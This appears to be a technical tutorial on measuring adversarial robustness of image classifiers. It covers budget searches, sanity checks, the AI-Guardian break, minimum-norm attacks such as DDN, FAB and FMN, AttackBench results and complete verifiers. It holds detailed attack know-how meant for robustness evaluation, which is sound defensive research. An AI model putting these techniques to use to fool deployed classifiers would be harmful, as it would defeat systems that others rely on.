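An early mistake in the search matters most because it discards the largest part of the range. Measuring success at 32/255 would take one run on this image and would be wrong 10% of the time. Searching for the threshold is more error-prone, although many of its errors are only a few levels.

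The seven runs below 22/255 cannot make the opposite error, because no successful change exists at those budgets. For a model without randomness, any error therefore makes the model look more robust than it is, so averaging over many images doesn't cancel the error. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) runs PGD inside a binary search and accordingly treats the result as an upper bound on the true minimum.

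The constant 10% is a simplification. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared PGD with exact minimal perturbation sizes, which a solver can prove for small networks. With a single random start, PGD found nearly all adversarial examples whose minimal size was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as that size approached the budget. PGD succeeds only if it starts at a point from which the gradient leads to an adversarial example, and such points are probably rare when the budget barely exceeds the minimum. False failures should therefore be most common just above the threshold, where bisection runs its last tests and a mistake changes the estimate least.

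Saturated losses can reverse this pattern, so the budget at which the search starts matters. On the ballot network, a cross-entropy search that first tested a ceiling of 16/255 would record about 65% of the images as censored. The same search started at 4/255 would succeed on about 83% of the images in its first run.

### Two checks on the curve

Carlini and colleagues recommend two checks that can expose false failures:

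- The success rate should rise as the budget grows. If it ever falls, the attack is probably flawed.
- An attack with no limit on the budget should succeed on every image, if only by replacing it with a picture from another class.

They ask for the success rate to rise strictly with the budget. A plateau does not by itself prove a mistake, but a drop on a fixed set of images does if the model is deterministic.

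Both checks are needed. A ResNet-20 trained on a simpler set of ballot marks kept 100% robust accuracy under the cross-entropy attack at every budget up to 255/255, so the attack's success rate never fell, but only because it was always zero. At 255/255 the attacker can turn any image into any other, so the attack must have been missing adversarial examples that existed. With the score-difference loss, accuracy at that budget was 0%.

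#### AI-Guardian

In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) used these checks to recognise a weak evaluation before breaking the defence. AI-Guardian places a secret pattern over part of each image before classifying it, and scrambles the class labels. In every plot of its published robustness curves, attack success fell in several places as the budget grew. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, one attack succeeded 20% of the time at a budget of 0.75 but less than 10% at 1.0.

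The evaluation also reported that attacks succeeded at most 30% of the time with a budget of 2.0, which is twice the full pixel range. Carlini calls this impossible, because an attacker with that budget could replace the image with any other. The evaluation further claimed that attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time even when they could replace the central 90% of the image.

Carlini recovered the secret pattern, its position and the label order by using the base model and querying the defended one. With this information, a targeted attack succeeded 92% of the time at a budget of only 0.25, and the model's accuracy fell to 0%. The published curves came from attacks that lacked this information.

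#### Curves that level off

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports nearly flat curves for medical imaging models. For one family of networks, the average white-box success rate stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% while the budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255. The paper interprets this as a decoupling between perturbation size and success. If the attacks were close to ideal, however, about 93% of attacks would need no more than 2/255, about 6% would need more than 32/255, and almost none would fall between. It seems more likely that some attacks fail for a reason that a larger budget doesn't fix. An unbounded run on the surviving images would help to settle this. (In targeted attacks on vision-language models, the choice of target can also affect where the curve levels off.)

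Pintor and colleagues ran unbounded APGD on ten images for each of six published robust classifiers. It failed on all ten images for one classifier and on two to five for each of the others. These failures show that APGD can get stuck on models with respected robustness results, but the samples are small and don't show how far accuracy at 8/255 would fall under a better attack.

Researchers who know about the checks can still overestimate a defence's robustness. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) warned that an evaluation is probably too optimistic if accuracy doesn't reach zero under very large perturbations. Pintor and colleagues later reduced the measured robust accuracy of that paper's defence from 75% to 3% by running the attack for longer and steering it away from the class that the defence uses to reject suspicious inputs.

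An attack can also pass both checks and still be weak. If it needed twice the true minimum budget on every image, its curve would rise steadily to 100%, but every reported threshold would be double the true value.

### Remedies and their cost

#### Carrying successes upward

When an evaluator has run an attack at several budgets, any success at a smaller budget also counts at the larger ones. This needs no further runs, only a record of which images the attack succeeded on at each budget. In a separate test on 700 ImageNet images, Shirian and colleagues compared a cap of 64/255 with no cap. After five runs at each setting, the attack had succeeded on 661 images with the cap and 647 without it. On 18 images, it succeeded only with the cap. These images also count as successes for the uncapped setting, because it allows the same perturbations, and including them raises its success rate from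 92.4% to 95.0%.

This correction removes any falls in the curve, including those that would reveal a faulty attack. The evaluator should therefore keep the uncorrected curve for checking. Shirian and colleagues publish their curve without smoothing. Carrying successes upward also doesn't help within a single bisection, because the search never tests a higher budget after a success.

#### Repeating failures

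In the test on 700 images, going from one run to five raised the uncapped success rate from 88.71% to 92.43% and narrowed the gap between the two settings from 4 percentage points to 2. Carlini and colleagues say that using at least ten random starts has proved effective.

Repeating every failure is expensive, because most failures in a search are genuine. A cheaper method is to repeat only the highest budget that failed. Bisection always ends one level above that budget, so if the answer is too high, the failure there must have been false. If a repeat succeeds, the search resumes below it. For the image with a threshold of 22/255 and a 10% rate of independent false failures, the options compare like this:

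| Method | Runs if none fails wrongly | Chance of an answer above 22/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling, then bisection | 10 | 27% |
| The same, with up to three attempts at each budget | 24 | 0.3% |
| The same, with two repeats at the highest failing budget | 12 | about 0.3% |
| Steps of 4/255, then bisection | 8 | 19% |
| One level at a time | 22 | 10% |

These figures hold only if restarts fail independently. If the gradient is zero, every restart may fail for the same reason, and the evaluator then has to change the loss or the attack. Pintor and colleagues changed the loss when they tested defensive distillation, an early defence whose training saturates the network's last layer. Computing the loss from the raw scores reduced the defence's measured robust accuracy from 95% to 1%.

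#### Sweeping more finely

A finer sweep reduces the error from each false failure, because the next test is only slightly higher. If the search goes up one level at a time, it still misses 22/255 in 10% of cases, but in nine out of ten of those it returns 23/255. With steps of 4/255, the image is censored only if the runs at 24, 28 and 32 all fail, which has a 0.1% chance, compared with 10% under doubling. This sweep needs two fewer runs than doubling for a threshold of 22/255, but 27 runs instead of 14 for a threshold of 100/255.

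#### Defining success for random models

When a model's predictions are random, the same change δ to an input x may cause a misclassification on some passes and not on others. The evaluator can define p(δ) as the probability that the model misclassifies x + δ, and choose a required level q, such as one half. The minimal epsilon is then the smallest ε for which some change with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε has p(δ) ≥ q. Under this definition, an ideal attack that succeeds at one budget again succeeds at every larger budget.

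The evaluator has to estimate p(δ) by classifying the same altered image many times. With 100 passes, the standard error is at most five percentage points. A single pass would take less computation, but it could make the reported threshold too low. Suppose that in each of the seven runs below 22/255, the attack finds a change that fools the model on 10% of passes. A one-pass test would then have a 52% chance of accepting at least one of these changes.

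Carlini and colleagues also suggest attacking the model with its randomness fixed at one value. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault unrelated to the randomness. Once the attack works, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and check that the success rate begins to fall.

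## Can an attack look for the smallest perturbation directly?

A minimum-norm attack searches directly for the smallest successful perturbation. One run returns a successful image and its distance from the original, so the evaluator doesn't need an outer search over budgets. Many of these attacks build on the linear classifier, where the smallest perturbation can be found without a search.

### The distance to a linear boundary

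Suppose a classifier computes the score w·x + b for an image x and gives the correct label whenever the score is positive. This score is the image's margin. A change δ alters it by w·δ, and Hölder's inequality limits that amount:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖p × ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm with index q is the dual of the norm with index p. The dual of l∞ is l1, and l2 is its own dual. To change the label, the attacker has to remove the whole margin, so the smallest successful change has size

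margin / ‖w‖q.

If a linear classifier has a margin of 0.6 and weights whose absolute values add up to 20, the l∞ distance to the decision boundary is 0.6/20 = 0.03, or 7.65/255. The attacker reaches the boundary by moving every pixel value by 0.03 against the sign of its weight. A search that doubles the budget and then bisects, using only whole multiples of 1/255, would take six attack runs to return 8/255.

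The formula leaves out the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. If some pixels are already at their limit, the rest have to move further. With more than two classes, the attacker applies the formula to the score difference between the correct class and each wrong class and takes the smallest distance.

In a neural network, the gradient of the score difference takes the place of w, but it changes from point to point. DeepFool, an early attack, computes the step for the linear case, takes it and repeats until the label changes. It then stops, even if a closer adversarial example exists. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran DeepFool on the robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Its successful perturbations had an average l2 length of 1.49, while the smallest successful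 perturbation that any of three attacks found for each image averaged 0.66.

### A penalty on size

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put size and misclassification into a single objective. For a target class t, their l2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c × f(x + δ),

where f(x′) = max(highest score of any other class − score of t, 0).

The scores are the network's raw outputs. Once the target class has the highest score, f is zero and only the size of the change is left to minimise. To keep pixel values valid, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and optimises v, which can take any value.

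Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f and found that the worst produced perturbations three times as large as the best. Cross-entropy, which earlier work had favoured, did badly. Its gradient is tiny at the original image and hundreds of thousands of times larger near the boundary, so no single value of c works well along the whole path.

The constant c sets the weight on reaching the target label relative to keeping the perturbation small. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but it moved directly towards the target class and produced larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a modified binary search to look for the smallest c that succeeds. For 70% of attacks, the resulting distance was within 5% of the distance at the best c, and for 98% it was within 30%.

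This binary search is over c, not ε, and two images with the same minimal distance can need different values of c. For a linear classifier with margin m and weights of l2 length g, moving a distance d straight towards the boundary gives an objective of d² + c(m − gd), which is lowest at d = cg/2. The boundary is at distance m/g, so the attack reaches it only if c is at least 2m/g². An image with m = 0.6 and g = 2 has a minimal distance of 0.3 and needs c = 0.3, while an image with m = 6 and g = 20 has the same minimal distance but needs only c = 0.03. We therefore can't infer from a failure at some value of c whether an attack would succeed at any particular budget.

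Rony and colleagues found that the best c for an MNIST image ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. With nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each, the attack used about 36,000 gradient computations on CIFAR-10.

The l∞ version needs a different penalty, because the l∞ norm depends only on the largest change. Gradient descent shrinks that change until another pixel's change is the largest, and the attack oscillates between them. Carlini and Wagner penalise every change above a threshold τ. They start with τ = 1, multiply it by 0.9 each time all the changes are below it, and stop when any change is not.

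Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with a fixed-budget attack run inside a search over ε. The fixed-budget attack took small gradient-sign steps, much like PGD without a random start. For the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, the search found smaller perturbations on average (0.0078 against 0.0092). For the hardest target class, Carlini and Wagner's attack found smaller ones (0.019 against 0.023), but it was about ten times slower.

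### A limit that moves at every step

Rony and colleagues designed Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) to avoid the search for c. It works in l2 and keeps a current limit ε, which starts at 1. Each step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, scale it to a set length and add it to the perturbation.
2. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the current image already fools the model, or by 1 + γ if it doesn't.
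3. Stretch or shrink the perturbation to a length of exactly ε, then clip the pixel values to the valid range.

The attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it found. Rony and colleagues set γ to 0.05. If 100 steps all succeeded, ε would fall to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. At roughly that size, rounding leaves a change of one level in a single pixel value.

Bisection runs a whole attack before it changes the budget, and it never corrects a false failure. DDN changes the limit after every gradient, so a false failure does less harm. The failure raises the limit by 5% for one step, and the next success lowers it again.

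On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, DDN with 100 steps found perturbations with a mean length of 0.150 in 4.7 seconds, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took about 30 minutes to reach 0.154. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack found smaller perturbations, with a mean of 1.396 compared with 1.456 for DDN. On ImageNet, DDN took just under ten minutes and Carlini and Wagner's attack took more than 35 hours. DDN's mean was also lower there, at 0.383 compared with 0.469, but it failed on 0.4% of the images.

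### Attacks that follow the boundary

#### Fast Adaptive Boundary

FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. It repeats the linear calculation like DeepFool but keeps pulling the result towards the original image. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Estimate the distance from the current point to the boundary with each wrong class, using the dual-norm formula, and choose the nearest boundary.
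2. Find the closest valid point on that linear boundary to the current point, and the closest one to the original image.
3. Move to a weighted average of these two points, going slightly past the boundary.
4. If the new point fools the model, save it if it is the closest so far, and then go back 10% of the way to the original image.

The weight on the original image's projection is

α = min(d / (d + d₀), α_max),

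where d is the current point's distance to the linear boundary and d₀ is the original image's. When the current point is almost on the boundary, α is close to zero and the attack stays near that point, where its linear estimate is most reliable. After the last iteration, three more tests on the line between the best point and the original image remove some of the remaining overshoot.

FAB has no step size to tune. Multiplying all the network's raw scores by a constant also doesn't change its result, so large scores don't stop it as they stopped cross-entropy attacks on the ballot classifiers. Its main drawback is that it needs a gradient for every wrong class. In AttackBench, one version of FAB used about 360 forward and 1,620 backward passes per CIFAR-10 image, which is consistent with two forward and nine backward passes per iteration. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, computing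 all these gradients would be impractical without restricting the candidate classes.

#### Starting from the far side

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, start from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as a photograph of another class. A binary search of up to ten steps between this image and the original finds the boundary. The attack then walks along the boundary towards the original. At each step it solves

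minimise ‖x − x̃ − δ‖p subject to b·δ = c, ‖δ‖₂² ≤ r and valid pixel values.

Here x is the original image, x̃ the current point and δ the next step. The vector b is the gradient of the score difference, and c is how much that difference must change for the step to land on the boundary. The limit r keeps the step short enough for the linear estimate to hold.

The attack starts far from the original image because gradients near that image may be useless, while those at the boundary are more likely to be informative. Results on two networks by Mądry and colleagues fit this explanation. On their MNIST network, the attack's median l2 distance was 1.15, compared with 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On their CIFAR-10 network, the medians were 0.72, 0.73 and 0.75, in the same order. How much the choice of attack affects the measured distance can therefore vary greatly between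 models.

### Fast Minimum-Norm

DDN's rescaling to an exact length works poorly in other norms, above all in those that favour changing few pixels. Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, changed the method so that it works in l0, l1, l2 and l∞. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) shortens a perturbation that exceeds the limit but leaves smaller ones alone. Its loss L is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and it updates ε by three rules:

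- If no image has fooled the model yet, ε becomes ‖δ‖p + L / ‖∇L‖q.
- If an earlier image fooled the model but the current one doesn't, ε becomes ε(1 + γ).
- If the current image fools the model, ε becomes either ε(1 − γ) or the smallest successful distance so far, whichever is lower.

The first rule is the linear formula applied at the current point. In the example with a margin of 0.6 and an l1 gradient norm of 20, δ starts at zero, so the first limit is 0.03. For a linear model, this would already be the smallest successful perturbation size. Once the attack has found an image that the model misclassifies, the other two rules move the limit back and forth across the boundary. The factor γ shrinks during the run from 0.05 or 0.3 to 0.0001, so these movements become smaller and the distance settles.

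FMN converges quickly. On three robust CIFAR-10 networks under l∞, it took 14 to 22 queries to come within 10% of the distance it found after 1,000 queries.

When Pintor, Roli and colleagues tuned each attack's settings separately for every image, the median l∞ distance on one of these networks was almost the same for FMN, FAB and Brendel and colleagues' attack (0.032 to 0.033). With one setting for the whole dataset, the median was 0.034 for FMN, 0.038 for FAB and 0.044 for Brendel and colleagues' attack. The second comparison is closer to ordinary use, because few evaluators can run an attack ten or more times per image just to choose its settings.

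FMN does not always find the smallest perturbations. On an MNIST network trained to make its robustness provable, DDN found a median l2 distance of 0.79, compared with 0.94 for FMN. Pintor, Roli and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images may hinder FMN's first steps.

### APGD-min

APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, needs a fixed budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, turned it into a minimum-norm attack called APGD-min. A single run adapts the radius separately for each image:

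1. Set the first radius with the dual-norm estimate of the distance to the boundary.
2. Take an APGD step and project the result into the current radius.
3. After a success, shrink the radius towards the smallest successful distance so far. After a failure, expand it.
4. Multiply the step size by the ratio of the new radius to the old one.
5. At set checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step size and restart from the best adversarial example.

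The changes in radius become smaller over the run, as in FMN. Step 4 avoids the problems of a fixed step size.

### Scoring an attack against the best known result

With this many attacks, an evaluator needs a way to tell which ones come close to the minimum perturbation. The true minimum is unknown for large networks, so Cinà and colleagues compare each attack with the best result from a pool of attacks. For each image, they take the smallest successful perturbation that any attack in the pool has found. The robustness curve drawn from these perturbation sizes is the attack frontier.

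Their optimality score compares areas under curves of robust accuracy:

score = (ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*).

Here ρ₀ is accuracy without an attack and ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the frontier. An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%.

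Suppose the frontier consists of the ten minimal values from the first section, which run from 1/255 to 20/255. Then ρ₀ is 1 and, in units of 1/255, ε₀ is 20 and A* is 7.9. If an attack's distances are all 10% larger than the frontier's, its area up to ε₀ is 8.49 and it scores 95%. If they are all twice as large as the frontier's, it scores 61%.

The score also depends on the most robust image. If the last value were 40 instead of 20, the attack with the 10% error would score 98% instead of 95%, because its errors would make up a smaller share of the total area. Small differences between scores on different models therefore mean little. The frontier also depends on the pool and may lie above the true minimum.

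### Wrapped searches against native methods

AttackBench applies this score to 102 implementations of 20 attacks, on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. Cinà and colleagues report 815 experiments in total, but their breakdown, 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet, adds up to 650. Minimum-norm attacks run unchanged and fixed-budget attacks run inside the ten-run search, all under the cap of 2,000 passes per image.

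On CIFAR-10, the best native method (a minimum-norm attack) and the best wrapped attack in each norm had these average scores:

| Norm | Best native method | Score | Best wrapped attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | σ-zero | 98.4 | PGD for l0 | 66.7 |
| l1 | PDPGD | 93.2 | APGD for l1 | 90.9 |
| l2 | DDN | 92.9 | APGD | 92.9 |
| l∞ | PDPGD | 90.8 | Targeted APGD | 97.6 |

PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) is a minimum-norm attack that works in all four norms, while σ-zero works only in l0. Targeted APGD tries several wrong classes and keeps the best result. Ordinary APGD did almost as well under l∞, scoring 97.5.

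On ImageNet, the gap under l∞ was small, with targeted APGD at 99.2 and PDPGD at 98.2. Under l0, the gap was even larger than on CIFAR-10, with σ-zero at 99.8 and wrapped PGD at 39.2. A likely reason is that under l0, PGD must select which pixels to change as well as how much to change them, and each short run has to select them again.

#### Running time

APGD has an advantage under l∞, but its CIFAR-10 runs took 711.5 seconds, compared with 284.6 for PDPGD. Most of this difference probably comes from how the software handles batches, not from the search itself. When Cinà and colleagues attacked one image at a time, APGD took 10.0 seconds and PDPGD 12.4. In the main test, a wrapped version of ordinary PGD took only 281.8 seconds in Adversarial Library, the only library they tested that lets each image in a batch have its own budget.

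#### The same attack in different libraries

Two implementations of the same attack can differ more in score than two different attacks. Under l1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) scored about 26. ART uses five random starts by default, while the original uses one. With five starts per budget, the attack used up its 2,000 passes before the search had tried the smaller budgets.

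On ImageNet, by contrast, the original APGD scored only 39.1 under l∞ and 36.2 under l2, while the version in Adversarial Library scored 97.0 and 95.9. The original used cross-entropy by default, and Adversarial Library used a ratio of score differences, which doesn't saturate in the same way. The l∞ gap between the two versions was 58 points, compared with one point between the best wrapped and native attacks in that test.

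Some attacks score low because they hardly ran. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, Foolbox's version of the attack by Brendel and colleagues used 634 forward passes and no backward passes under l2. Its success rate was 5.4%, about the share of images that the network misclassifies without any attack. The attack apparently never got past the search for a starting point, so this result is not evidence against the method. Such faults are easy to catch by comparing the recorded number of gradients with the expected number.

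#### A failure that the usual checks miss

A minimum-norm attack gives each image one distance, so its success rate can never fall as the budget grows, and the dips that can reveal a weak fixed-budget attack never appear. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in AttackBench has a defence that makes its gradients misleading. Against this network, FAB from Adversarial Library found adversarial examples for 99.9% of the images under l∞, but they were almost never close to the originals, and its optimality score was only 0.6%. Wrapped APGD from the same library had an optimality score of 95.8%.

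Such a result passes both checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend, and only a comparison with another attack shows that the distances are far too large.

### Bundling several attacks

No attack in AttackBench had an average score of 100%, so even the best one missed smaller perturbations that others had found. Attack bundling runs several attacks on each image and keeps the smallest successful perturbation. Suppose attack A finds distances of 5 and 9 on two images and attack B finds 8 and 6. Each has a mean of 7, but the bundle's mean is 5.5. A bundle can't do worse than any of its members, but it takes as much computation as all of them combined.

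Rony and colleagues tested DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DDN on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. At an l2 budget of 1.5, the network's robust accuracy was 93.1% under DeepFool, 73.0% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, 69.9% under DDN, and 67.3% under all three combined. Weaker attacks can therefore succeed on images where the strongest one fails.

#### How the Adversarial Frontiers ensembles are built

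Running every attack to its limit wastes computation when several find the same perturbations. Scionis and colleagues therefore choose both the attacks and the number of queries for each, counting both forward and backward passes as queries. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including APGD-min, FMN, DDN, PDPGD and σ-zero. They add five random restarts where an attack allows it, as well as runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. A targeted run counts as a success if it produces any wrong label.

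They first run everything in the pool for up to 1,000 queries on 17 robust networks, recording the smallest distance after every 10 queries. From these records they build the ensemble greedily:

1. Start with no queries for any run.
2. For every allowed increase, calculate the gain in average optimality score divided by the number of added queries.
3. Make the increase with the largest gain per query.
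4. Repeat until the total budget is used up or nothing improves the score.

The procedure increases allocations in multiples of 100 queries and produces ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each ensemble extends the one before, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and continue the same run if necessary. Under l∞, the smallest ensemble allocates 800 queries to FMN and the other 3,200 to two versions of APGD-min with different losses and their restarts. Only the largest ensemble includes PDPGD.

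#### Curve-wide results against AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues tested the ensembles on 13 other networks, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. AutoAttack returns one robust accuracy per budget, so they ran it at ten budgets per network and drew straight lines between the results. Averaging their scores over the 13 networks gives:

| Norm | AutoAttack | Ensemble, 4,000 queries | Ensemble, 12,000 queries | Networks where the ensemble scored at least as high (4,000 / 12,000) |
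|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 8 / 13 |
| l2 | 97.1 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 12 / 12 |
| l∞ | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 9 / 10 |

The clearest gain is in l2. Under l∞, the difference is small enough to be affected by drawing straight lines between measured points. Where the true curve is convex, a straight line between two of its points lies above it and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. The frontier also comes from the same pool as the ensembles, which slightly favours the ensembles. At the single l∞ budget that RobustBench uses for each dataset, AutoAttack was still stronger on average, by 0.2 percentage points of robust accuracy.

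The stronger argument for the ensembles is the number of queries needed for a whole curve. On the 13 networks, AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image for one l∞ budget, depending mostly on how many images survived its first attacks. Ten budgets need ten such runs, while an ensemble gives the whole curve from one set of distances. Building the ensembles took many more queries, but Scionis and colleagues have published the allocations. The scores on new networks also differed by less than 0.4 percentage points from those on the 17 networks used for the selection.

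### When to use which method

Under l∞, a wrapped search is usually enough if it uses a strong attack such as APGD, a loss that doesn't saturate and a separate budget for each image. It is also easier to use when a defence needs a specially written attack, since any fixed-budget attack can go inside the search unchanged. A slow success test is another reason to choose it, because the test can be applied only at the end of each run, whereas DDN and FMN need the result at every step to set the next limit.

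A native method is the better choice under l0, where the wrapped attacks in AttackBench performed much worse. It also makes more sense when computation is limited. With 100 gradients per image, a ten-run search has only ten steps for each budget, while DDN can use all 100 on one continuous attack. Under l1 and l2 the scores are close, so the quality of the available code matters more than the type of attack.

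For an unfamiliar defence, it is safer to run one attack of each type and keep the smaller distance for every image. If the two distances often differ widely, at least one attack is failing, and the evaluator should find out why before reporting either result.

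## How far above the true minimum can the reported budget lie?

Comparing attacks exposes a weak one only if another attack does better. If all of them miss the same nearby adversarial example, their reported budgets may agree and still be too high. Ruling this out requires a proof that no smaller perturbation works.

A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. For a given image, it establishes a certified radius, a budget below which no attack can succeed. The verifier and the attack together enclose the value that the evaluator wants:

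certified radius ≤ true minimal epsilon ≤ smallest budget at which an attack succeeded.

A successful attack proves the second inequality. A failed attack proves nothing, and a failed attempt at certification is informative only if the verifier is complete, meaning that, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or an adversarial example.

### A certificate at 3/255 and an attack at 7/255

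Suppose a verifier certifies an image up to 3/255 and the best attack succeeds at 7/255. The attack's value is then at most 7/3, or about 2.3, times the true minimum. The image is robust at 2/255 and vulnerable at 8/255 whatever anyone computes next, but its status at 5/255 is open. Further work at 5/255 could have these effects:

| Computation at 5/255 | Outcome | Interval afterwards (in 1/255) |
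|---|---|---|
| Stronger attack | success | 3 to 5 |
| Stronger attack | failure | 3 to 7 |
| Tighter incomplete verifier | proof | 5 to 7 |
| Tighter incomplete verifier | no proof | 3 to 7 |
| Complete verifier | adversarial example | 3 to 5 |
| Complete verifier | proof | 5 to 7 |
| Complete verifier | runs out of time | 3 to 7 |

Two finished runs of a complete verifier, at 5/255 and then at 4/255 or 6/255, would narrow the interval to one level. More attack runs can only lower the upper end. If the true minimum is 7/255, they will keep failing at smaller budgets, but those failures won't prove that 7/255 is the minimum.

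The same ordering holds for a whole test set. At any budget, the share of images that a verifier certifies is at most the true robust accuracy, which is at most the accuracy under attack.

### Why certificates fall short

Many verifiers are built for networks of ReLU neurons, which turn an input z into max(z, 0). Take a toy network with one input, which the attacker changes by δ (in units of 1/255), and suppose its margin is

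6 − max(δ, 0) − max(−δ, 0).

The label stays correct while the margin is positive. Only one of the two neurons can be above zero at a time, so together they subtract |δ| from the margin. The true minimal epsilon is therefore 6/255.

Interval arithmetic, the kind of verification that takes the least compute, bounds each neuron separately. At a budget of ε, each neuron lies between 0 and ε, so the method guarantees only a margin of at least 6 − 2ε. It certifies the input up to 3/255, half the true value, because it allows for both neurons being at their maximum together. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

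In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake compared certified lower bounds with the exact minimum perturbation. On small MNIST networks with ordinary training, the best of several certified bounds averaged less than half the exact l∞ minimum.

A low certificate can therefore reflect the verifier's limits more than the model's robustness. For one MNIST network at a budget of 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1), Tjeng and colleagues could prove only that the error under an ideal attack was between 14.4% and 30.8%. They then set most of the network's smallest weights to zero, which barely changed its ordinary error. The range narrowed to 15.0–18.3%, mainly because the verifier ran out of time on fewer images.

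### Exact minima

A complete verifier avoids the error in the toy network by treating positive and negative δ separately. The margin is 6 − δ when δ is positive and 6 + δ when δ is negative. In both cases, the margin is linear and reaches zero at a distance of 6.

For larger networks, Tjeng and colleagues leave the splitting to a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u positive. The program describes its output y with a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

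y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), y ≤ u × a.

Setting a to 0 forces y to 0, and setting a to 1 forces y to equal z. The layers between the neurons are already linear. The solver then minimises ε while ensuring that no pixel value moves by more than ε, all pixel values stay valid, and some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one.

The evaluator can also bisect on ε, checking at each value whether an adversarial example exists. Reluplex, an early complete verifier, performs this check by combining linear programming with the logic of a satisfiability solver. Bisection is safer with a complete verifier than with an attack, because a completed run never misses an existing adversarial example. The only problem is that some runs don't finish.

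#### What makes a network hard to verify

Deciding whether any perturbation within a given budget succeeds is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Each neuron that could be on or off within the budget can double the number of cases to check, so 100 such neurons can give up to about 10³⁰ cases. Solvers rule out most cases without examining them, but no known method does so efficiently for every network.

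Neurons that stay on or stay off for every perturbation within the budget need no splitting. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 neurons at a budget of 0.1. The network trained to optimise a certified bound had an average of 121 undecided neurons per image, and verification took 3.5 seconds. The network trained on PGD examples had 546 undecided neurons and took 136 seconds.

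The largest network tested had 107,496 neurons, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. But the network misclassified 73% of the test images without any attack, so its size alone is little evidence that the method would work on a useful model.

#### Current network sizes

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the networks on which seven current verifiers competed. They include:

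- image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, with a limit of 100 seconds per image;
- two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each and only two or three layers, at a budget of 1/255;
- VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, on tasks that range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values.

These are the sizes of the networks that the competition set, and the verifiers did not necessarily solve them all. Parameter counts are also misleading, because some of the larger networks had very few inputs. An image generator with up to 68 million parameters had only five inputs. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) states that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of parameters.

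Other recent work tries to reduce the computation that verification needs. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) verifies images together when the network processes them in similar ways. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) allows a small risk of error and obtains certified budgets up to 3.31 times as large as those of related methods. Its results hold with at least 99% confidence, and at exactly 99% per image, about ten in every thousand certificates could be wrong.

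Even exact answers depend on rounding. The VNN-COMP organisers found adversarial examples that worked on one machine but failed on another. At the decision boundary, the two highest scores are almost equal, so a tiny numerical difference can decide the label.

### How far attacks overshoot

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared the distances found by Carlini and Wagner's attack with exact minima. They tested 90 cases, targeting each of the nine wrong digits for ten MNIST images, on a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. In each case, they started from the attack's distance and bisected with Reluplex until the interval containing the minimum was narrower than 0.001.

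Under l∞, the search finished in 38 of the 90 cases. In these, the attack's mean distance was 0.042, the mean exact minimum was 0.038, and the average gap was 11.6%. The finished cases had smaller distances than the rest, so the gap may differ for images that are harder to attack. On a version of the network trained on adversarial examples, the search finished in 81 cases and the average gap was again 11.6%.

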